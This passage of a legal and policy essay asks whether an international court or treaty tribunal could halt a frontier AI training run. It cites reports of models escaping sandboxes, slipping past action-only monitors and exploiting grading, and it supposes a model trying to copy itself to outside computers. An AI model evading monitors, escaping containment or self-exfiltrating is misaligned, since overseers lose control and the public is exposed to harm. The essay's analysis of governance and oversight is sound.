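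The respondent could make three main arguments against the extension. First, the Court was writing about the environment in 2025. It cited "global environmental commons" to explain why all states have an interest in the duty, and a file of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is neither a commons nor a pollutant. Second, the Court called the standard for climate change stringent because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had "indisputably established" the risk, and no body of similar authority has found the same about AI. Third, customary law develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, and states have mostly avoided binding rules on AI. *The UN General Assembly Adopts US-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* describes the Assembly's first resolution on AI, from 2024, as setting goals and principles without creating rules or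 starting work on a treaty.

The applicant has a reasonable chance on the legal reading of plausibility, because the general wording of *Corfu Channel* supports its interpretation. The argument is strongest for biological weapons, since a pathogen that spreads across a border causes physical harm to people and perhaps to the environment. It is weaker for a model that acts on computer networks, because lawyers can dispute whether the harm resembles that in the older cases. The ICJ has also become less receptive to novel rights, as in its 2025 decision against Equatorial Guinea.

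The breach reading would be less of an obstacle here than in a genocide case. Due diligence does not depend on a hidden intention, and an applicant could use a government's public laws to show that nobody had to assess or approve a large training run.

Any state might be able to bring the claim. The Court held in 2025 that states owe duties to protect the climate to the international community as a whole, so even a state that has suffered no injury can demand that a breach stop. If the duty covered AI, a court might extend this reasoning to AI. But the court would still need the respondent's consent to jurisdiction, so this would not help against the United States.

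### Would stopping the training protect the right?

Whether a training pause meets the link condition depends on when the danger arises. The respondent would argue that training only produces a model, and that any harm comes later, when people use it. On that view, an order against release would protect the applicant just as well, and training could continue.

This is a good answer if the applicant fears that the public will misuse the model. It is weaker if the model could do damage inside the company, for instance by acting through the company's computers during testing, or if a foreign government could steal it once trained. The applicant would have to specify which danger it feared. If it feared that the model would escape, it could ask the Court to require the company to keep the model off outside networks. That measure would be more clearly linked to the harm than a halt in training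 would be, and would burden the company less.

### The evidence from late 2026

Few judges would doubt that human extinction or a global epidemic would be irreparable. The applicant would find it harder to show a real risk of either occurring before the final decision. In December 2026, it could file several kinds of evidence of that risk.

Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. The ICJ can easily take more than three years to decide a case, so if Christiano is right, the harm could occur before a judgment, which would meet the urgency condition.

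Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that both companies had found such models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Unlike most outside experts, these employees have seen the systems. But the judges could not question unnamed employees, and the ICJ held in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States that press reports can support other evidence but cannot prove facts alone.

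An applicant could cite developers' own risk assessments as evidence. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns weapons that are already known. Such an admission is valuable because the developer had no interest in exaggerating the danger to a court. But such a document also describes safeguards, which the respondent would quote.

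**Findings by public bodies.** In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When testers told recent models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often slipped past a monitor that could see only their actions. This is probably the best evidence of the four, because a government institute ran the tests and other researchers can repeat them.

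Together these sources would meet the lenient standard of *Nuclear Tests*, but they are weaker evidence than the UN reports that The Gambia had in 2020. No official body has found that a particular training run poses a serious risk.

That gap matters because most of the evidence is about AI in general. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over three years, spread evenly over 100 large runs. Stopping one run would reduce the danger by about a tenth of a percentage point. With eight billion lives at stake, that would still prevent eight million deaths on average, more than almost any other court order could. But a judge who asks whether this run poses a "real" risk may decide that a chance of one in a thousand is too small.

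### What the respondent would answer

The respondent would first point to disagreement among experts. Druzin and colleagues themselves write that scientists have reached no consensus on whether AI poses an existential threat, and that most of the experts who warn of one do not claim that it is probable. In *Pulp Mills* the ICJ refused to act on disputed predictions about factories, which scientists understood much better than AI. An applicant also could not point to any agreed damage from AI like the depleted stock in the tuna case.

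Disagreement among experts should not by itself defeat the request, since precaution is meant to deal with it. The respondent would do better to argue that the experts cannot yet say what a safe run looks like, so if the Court halted the run until the danger had passed, nobody would know when it could resume.

Next, the respondent would point to voluntary safeguards. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Such commitments would help the respondent's case somewhat, because a government that has arranged them has not simply disregarded the risk. But the climate opinion requires rules that are monitored and enforced, and a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when a competitor gets ahead.

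A promise by the state would be much more effective. Ecuador gave the Court such a promise about Mexico's embassy. In an AI case, the respondent could promise that the company would not release the model or connect it to outside networks until independent auditors had approved it. The promise would bind the state and might remove the urgency without stopping the training run. The applicant would then have to show that the danger existed even while the model was isolated, which would require the internal evidence that companies are least willing to share.

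Finally, the respondent could argue that a halt would achieve nothing because companies elsewhere would continue. The ICJ rejected a similar argument in the climate opinion, holding that each state is responsible for its own part in a shared problem. The argument is stronger when applied to urgency, because the order does not protect the applicant if the same catastrophe is about equally likely whether or not this training run goes ahead.

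### What courts did about the Large Hadron Collider

Courts have faced requests to stop a scientific project because it might destroy the world. Before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics claimed that the collisions could create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. They sued in Switzerland, Germany, Hawaii and Strasbourg. According to Physics World, no court had ruled on the merits of these suits by early 2010.

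The European Court of Human Rights acted fastest. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the court refused to block the start of the Large Hadron Collider, planned for 10 September 2008, but left open a complaint that the experiment violated the right to life. Individuals can bring cases there, so people worried about AI would not need a government to act for them. But the court has jurisdiction only over its member states, which include neither the United States nor China.

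In Hawaii, Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued CERN and several American agencies over the Large Hadron Collider. The district court dismissed the case in September 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*. The Ninth Circuit agreed in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), because Wagner had to show a "credible threat of harm" and speculative fear was not enough. The United States was also only an observer at CERN, so an order against it would not have stopped the collider.

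An AI case would be stronger on control, because a state has power over the data centres on its territory. It would also be stronger on credibility. The collider's safety reviews in 2003 and 2008 relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause higher-energy collisions throughout the universe billions of times a second, and the Earth is still here. Nobody can offer similar reassurance about AI, because these models have no natural equivalent with a long safety record.

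Germany's Constitutional Court (BVerfG) examined the problem most carefully. A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to press CERN to limit the collider's energy until someone had disproved the danger by experiment. In its decision of 18 February 2010, the court set out its own sliding scale, under which the greater the potential harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. A disaster of apocalyptic size must be "practically excluded" according to the current state of science and technology.

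The complainant still lost, because the court would consider the size of the harm only if she first presented a coherent warning. She could not do this by citing isolated warnings, distrusting the laws of physics in general, or describing a chain of events that nobody could test independently. Even the scientists who took her side claimed only that others had not disproved their theory. The judges reasoned that if this were enough, anyone could block any research project by inventing a catastrophe it might cause.

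Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) shows why a court needs such a filter. American judges deciding on a preliminary injunction may compare the hardship to each side. An injunction would have left thousands of CERN's workers idle, while the possible harm from refusing one was the death of everyone on Earth. Even discounted to odds of one in a million, the death of eight billion people comes to 8,000 deaths on average, so the plaintiff wins the comparison even when the evidence is very weak.

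The warnings about AI would probably pass the German court's filter because they come from many leading researchers and describe a mechanism that laboratories can partly test. The court distinguished the collider from nuclear power, where everyone accepted that radioactivity could kill and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it. AI is somewhere between the two. Testers have observed models evading monitors, but whether this could lead to a catastrophe is still disputed.

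Passing the filter would not guarantee an order, because the German judges also left the scientific assessment to the government. They asked only whether it had considered the reasonable scientific views and reached its conclusion responsibly. A state could expect similar deference from most courts if it had commissioned a serious study of a training run, but not if it had never looked into the matter, since the same decision requires public authorities to use the available sources of knowledge and analyse the risk.

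### A narrower request

The collider plaintiffs asked for restrictions on the experiment. An applicant in an AI case would do better to ask for the procedural parts of due diligence. It could ask the Court to order the respondent to assess the run's risks, share the results, consult the states that might be affected and preserve the company's test records. A claim to be informed and consulted needs much less evidence of danger than a claim to have the run stopped. It is also urgent, because it loses most of its value once the run is over.

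ITLOS ordered this kind of cooperation in *MOX Plant* and *Land Reclamation*. The independent experts in *Land Reclamation* had a year for their study, but experts examining a four-month training run would need to report within weeks. The respondent would also have to give them access to a model that the company regards as its most valuable secret. The ICJ has been less receptive to procedural rights than ITLOS, but its emphasis on risk assessment and consultation in 2025 gives an applicant more support than Argentina had in 2006.

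Even this request would need a respondent that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The remaining possibility for the United States and China is another advisory opinion, which the General Assembly can request without any particular state's consent. The climate opinion took about 28 months from the Assembly's request, and the Court could not have ordered anyone to stop emitting in the meantime. An opinion on AI would come too late for any training run now planned, but it could settle whether the duty to prevent harm covers AI.

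## Would plausibility be a good threshold for an AI treaty's emergency halt?

A new treaty could give an international tribunal jurisdiction over the states where the leading AI developers work. Suppose the United States, China and most other states join such a treaty, which forbids training an AI system beyond a defined danger point. Halfway through a four-month training run, another state complains that the model is about to cross that point. The tribunal has a few days to decide whether to order an interim halt while experts examine the evidence. A plausible complaint would be a good reason to send in inspectors, and perhaps to stop the run for a few weeks, but a poor reason for a long halt, because plausibility does not measure how much harm a halt would prevent.

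### The argument for a low threshold

People who favour a low threshold can argue from four premises:

1. The harm may be irreversible.
2. Proof may come too late to prevent it.
3. A short halt is reversible.
4. A full review follows, so a mistaken halt soon ends.

If all four are true, wrongly ordering a halt causes a delay of a few weeks, while wrongly refusing one may be impossible to correct. The same comparison is the best defence of the 1999 Southern Bluefin Tuna order.

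The harm is irreversible only in some cases. A trained model is a file, and its developer can delete it as long as no copy exists elsewhere. If the model copies itself to outside computers or a foreign government steals it, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. A model can also escape before release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported another escape in September. Neither incident was a catastrophe, but both make it harder to argue that the danger begins only at release.

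Whether proof comes too late depends on how the treaty defines the danger point. If the limit is an amount of computing, inspectors could measure it within days, and the tribunal would need a low threshold only to grant them access. A limit on what the model can do is much harder to check. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about the danger of superhuman AI, defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely prove by experiment that an AI meets this definition, so the draft sets limits on computing power and presumes that any unauthorised development above them aims at superintelligence. This avoids having to prove intent, which made the genocide cases so difficult.

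A short halt is usually reversible for the run itself, because developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model and can resume from one. But according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI decided not to restart the run involved in the September escape and to begin a new one with more safeguards. It abandoned the run because of what it had learned, so the pause arguably worked as intended, but OpenAI lost much more than a few weeks of training time. OpenAI wrote that it had paused "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

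A developer can also use a delay productively. Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But Anthropic chose when to delay and did so before the run had started, whereas a tribunal would probably have to interrupt a run that was already using thousands of chips.

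The weakest premise is the promise of a full review. The ICJ took almost seven years to get from its first order against Myanmar to a judgment. Even a much faster tribunal might not get an answer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks contested judgment calls about blocking models are unavoidable "given the current state of the science of risk assessment". After 30 days the experts might report that they had found no fault but could not rule one out. The treaty would have to provide for that result. Continuing the halt could turn it into a permanent ban that nobody had justified, but if the halt lapsed, the run would resume with much the same risk as before.

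The argument also needs a fifth premise, that somebody will use the halt to find a fault, add a safeguard or secure the model. Stopping a run for a month and then resuming it unchanged only postpones the harm by a month.

### A simple decision rule

One way to include all of this is to order a halt if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the halt averts the harm, H is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of halting, in the same units as H. In the following example, p is the product of three other probabilities.

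| Quantity | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Chance that the finished model would escape | 2% |
| Chance that an escape would cause a disaster | 10% |
| Chance that a 30-day halt would find and fix the fault | 25% |
| p (the three chances multiplied) | 0.05% |
| H, the harm from the disaster | $10 trillion |
| C, the cost of a 30-day halt | $500 million |

The halt averts $5 billion of harm on average, ten times its cost, so the tribunal should order it. If the company can keep inspectors out, the model is just as dangerous, but the chance of finding the fault falls to 1 per cent. The halt would then avert only $200 million of harm on average, less than its cost, so the tribunal should refuse it.

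The rule becomes unworkable when H is very large. If a life is worth $10 million, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A halt costing $500 million would then be worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 160 million chance of preventing human extinction. No expert can tell a chance of 1 in 100 million from one of 1 in 10 billion, yet the rule would require a halt only in the first case. A state could win by alleging almost any way that extinction might occur, which is the difficulty Eric Johnson described in the collider litigation.

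The respondent could use the same trick by claiming that a halt would let a less careful developer take the lead, adding a 1 in 50 million chance of extinction. That would add $1.6 billion to C. If the halt had a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing extinction, it would avert only $800 million of harm on average. The tribunal would now have to refuse the halt on the basis of two guesses that nobody can check.

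So the rule is useful only if evidence supports the estimate of p. An AI tribunal could first require a coherent warning, as Germany's Constitutional Court did in the collider case, and reject a complaint that did not explain how the particular run might cause the disaster.

Much of the public disagreement about pausing AI is also about p, since both sides agree that the worst outcomes would be terrible. *Summary* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from the view that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Anyone who believes this will want a general ban and will see emergency halts as far too weak. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). On that view, a halt is an exceptional measure.

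### Why plausibility does not measure p

Plausibility concerns the applicant's legal claim, whereas p concerns what a halt would change. Consider two complaints under the imaginary treaty, which in this version limits computing power:

- A company is openly training a weather-forecasting model with more computing power than the treaty allows. The breach is certain, so the claim is plausible on any reading. But p is close to zero, because the model is harmless.
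- Another company is training a general model just below the limit, and testers have seen it trying to copy itself to outside computers. A halt might prevent real harm. But the treaty may give nobody a right to stop the run, so the claim could fail for lack of a plausible right.

Evidence of a breach is informative about p if the negotiators chose the danger point well, since runs beyond it should be more dangerous on average. Under the legal reading of plausibility, though, the tribunal would not consider that evidence, so its answer would be the same for every run.

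The conditions of irreparable harm and urgency come closer to p, but they measure the danger if no order is made, not how much an order would reduce it. A measure may satisfy the link condition even if it would help only a little. None of the five conditions covers C, which the ITLOS chamber in *Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire* considered only when choosing a remedy. A treaty that adopted only the word "plausible" would therefore leave out most of what the tribunal needs to know, above all how people would use the time gained by a halt.

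### Objections to a low threshold

A state could file a complaint just to delay a competitor. If five rival states each obtained a 30-day halt in turn, a four-month training run would take about nine months. The treaty could discourage this by applying each halt to all comparable runs, including those in the complaining state, much as ITLOS put the same kind of catch limit on all three tuna-fishing states. This would not deter a state with no AI industry from filing on behalf of an ally. The treaty could also require complaints to go through an independent inspectorate, or make an applicant pay for a halt it had sought in bad faith, though not for every complaint that failed.

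A company that resumes its run after a halt may never recover its lead. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A treaty that included China and stopped comparable runs everywhere would address much of this concern, although a halt would still hurt some developers more than others. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions even without such a treaty.

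Lifland's modelling suggests that halting one run might delay progress surprisingly little. Anthropic's six-week delay, during which other research continues, is estimated to push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate weakens the objection about lost leads, but it also weakens the case for a halt, because supporters cannot claim six weeks of extra safety from a delay of three days. The main benefit has to come from finding something wrong with that particular run.

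A complaint may depend on secret evidence, such as a leak from an employee or information from spying. The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website expects states to use satellites, signals intelligence and cyber capabilities to check on one another. The applicant may refuse to show such evidence to the respondent for fear of exposing its source, which would leave the respondent unable to answer it. In some security cases, British and Canadian courts use special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearance who examine the secret material and challenge it on behalf of the excluded party. An AI tribunal could do the same. It could also accept secret evidence for a first inspection but not for a renewal, because by then the inspectors should have evidence of their own that both sides can discuss.

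Several short halts can add up to a long one. It would be better to require new evidence for each further halt than to limit each training run to one, because a second warning may be more serious than the first. OpenAI's experience also counts against a one-halt limit, since the company paused frontier training twice in about three months and has not ruled out doing so again.

States disobey perhaps half of the ICJ's orders, and if only honest states obeyed a halt, the others would get ahead. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping the creation of superintelligence "would require something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. This is a strong objection to a permanent worldwide ban, which a single hidden project could defeat. But an interim halt would apply to one known training run, and inspectors on site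 could see whether the chips were working.

The developer might still continue in secret elsewhere. *If Anyone Builds It* would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and would deny such hardware to states outside the treaty. These rules would make a hidden run harder, but they require far more surveillance than any court now has.

### How a treaty could limit the mistakes

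| Design | What it helps prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum evidence | Halts based on a frightening story alone | Outsiders may have no access to the evidence |
| Automatic expiry | Temporary halts that become permanent | The danger may outlast the deadline |
| Partial stop | Unnecessary costs | The dangerous part may continue |
| Compulsory access for inspectors | Halts during which nobody learns anything | Inspectors could leak trade secrets |
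| Rising standard for each renewal | Long delays based on weak evidence | Some real faults are very hard to find |

Compulsory access seems the most valuable of these. In the invented example, it raised the chance of finding the fault from 1 to 25 per cent, which made an otherwise useless halt worthwhile. An inspection is also much less disruptive than a halt, so it should require less evidence. The draft in If Anyone Builds It partly does the opposite. The head of its proposed agency could tighten the limits on every developer immediately and alone, but a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site, would need a majority vote of the agency's Executive Council.

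A partial stop can be better than a halt that passes the decision rule. Suppose the tribunal could order a network ban, which would require the company to keep the model off outside networks. The ban would cost $50 million and have a 24 per cent chance of preventing the escape, while the halt would cost $500 million and have a 25 per cent chance. On average, the ban would avert $4.8 billion of harm, for a net benefit of $4.75 billion. The halt would avert $5 billion, for a net benefit of $4.5 billion. The tribunal should therefore compare the halt with other measures as well as with doing nothing.

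The example can also show why each renewal should need better evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that if the fault exists, the inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of finding it in the first 30 days, 10 per cent in the second 30 and 2 per cent in the third. Each month without a discovery also makes it slightly less likely that there is a fault.

| Period | Chance that the model would escape | Chance of finding the fault | Average harm averted | Cost |
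|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–30 | 2.0% | 25% | $5 billion | $500 million |
| Days 31–60 | 1.5% | 10% | $1.5 billion | $500 million |
| Days 61–90 | 1.4% | 2% | $270 million | $500 million |

Without new evidence, the tribunal should renew the halt once and then let it expire. The ICJ does not follow this practice, as its later orders in South Africa's case showed.

A treaty could combine these designs in stages. After a specific and plausible warning, inspectors would reach the site within two days and the model would be disconnected from outside networks. If the inspectors confirmed any part of the warning, or the company obstructed them, the tribunal could halt the run for 30 days. Renewing the halt would require evidence from the inspection. After 90 days the halt would end unless the tribunal found that the run had probably crossed the danger point, or probably would if it continued.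 The exact periods matter less than having the halt lapse by default, which gives the applicant a reason to look for evidence quickly. It also gives the company a reason to stall, so days on which it obstructed the inspectors should not count toward the time limits.

### Treaty drafts and the proposals of late 2026

The published treaty drafts mostly rely on fixed limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, would ban the development of AI systems above a set amount of computing. Nobody would have to show that a particular training run was dangerous, but the cap would also stop harmless runs and miss dangerous ones below it.

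In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. The coalition would halt the advance of dangerous capabilities until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist, and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

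The *If Anyone Builds It* draft comes closest to an emergency procedure. The Director-General of its agency could immediately lower the limits on computing or widen the restrictions on research "where inaction poses a security risk". The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none would have a veto. If the members could not agree within 24 hours, they would vote, and with ten members present, six votes would be enough.

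This power can be used quickly, and its automatic expiry is sensible. But "security risk" is at least as vague as "plausible", and the official who applied it would not have to hear the other side first. The power also covers general limits rather than individual runs, which makes it harder to use against one competitor but means that a warning about one developer would restrict every developer above the new limit.

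The proposals that AI companies made in November 2026 are less drastic. Amodei outlined American legislation that would let the government block a company from training a frontier model if the training presented, in the words Lifland quotes, "an unacceptable risk to the public". Officials would have to follow a "well-defined administrative process", to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power despite "many huge problems", because leaving the decision to the companies would be worse. An unacceptable risk would be as hard to define as plausibility, but this test at least concerns the danger itself and not only a legal claim.

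Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. It would start automatically, so no rival could trigger it with a false complaint and nobody would have to prove a danger first. But it would restrict only one use of a finished model and would not halt training, so it would do nothing about a model that escaped during training. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

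Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimates the corresponding delays at about two and four weeks if the company continues it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. The criticism is fair if the wait is supposed to prevent a catastrophe on its own, but two weeks is still a useful test of whether a company can keep a powerful new model out of its own research for a fixed period.

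In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But the essay does not specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had been more definite about enforcement in September. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that he called for mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

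| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global compute cap | The treaty's authors, in advance | The amount of computing | As long as the cap applies |
| Scher and colleagues | A coalition led by the United States and China | The scale of training and the type of research | Until development can proceed without catastrophic risk |
| If Anyone Builds It, emergency limits | The Director-General, then the Executive Council | A security risk from inaction | 30 days unless the Council approves |
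| Amodei, blocking power | The government | An unacceptable risk to the public | No period specified |
| Amodei, waiting period | Automatic, with an agency able to extend it | Significantly greater capabilities | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Anthropic's own wait | Anthropic | A model that advances the frontier | 14 days |
| Altman and Brockman | AI companies, by agreement | Whether the developer has demonstrated sufficient safeguards | Until it has |

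The main difference between OpenAI's proposal and a plausibility test is that the developer, not the complaining state, would have to make its case, by showing that it was safe to continue. That would suit a danger for which the company holds the best evidence. But the effect would depend on who judged whether the developer had shown this. A strict outside body might never be satisfied, because so little is known about testing these models, and the threshold would then amount to a ban. If the companies judged their own safeguards, they could pass every threshold without delaying their work. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, calls the plan a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".
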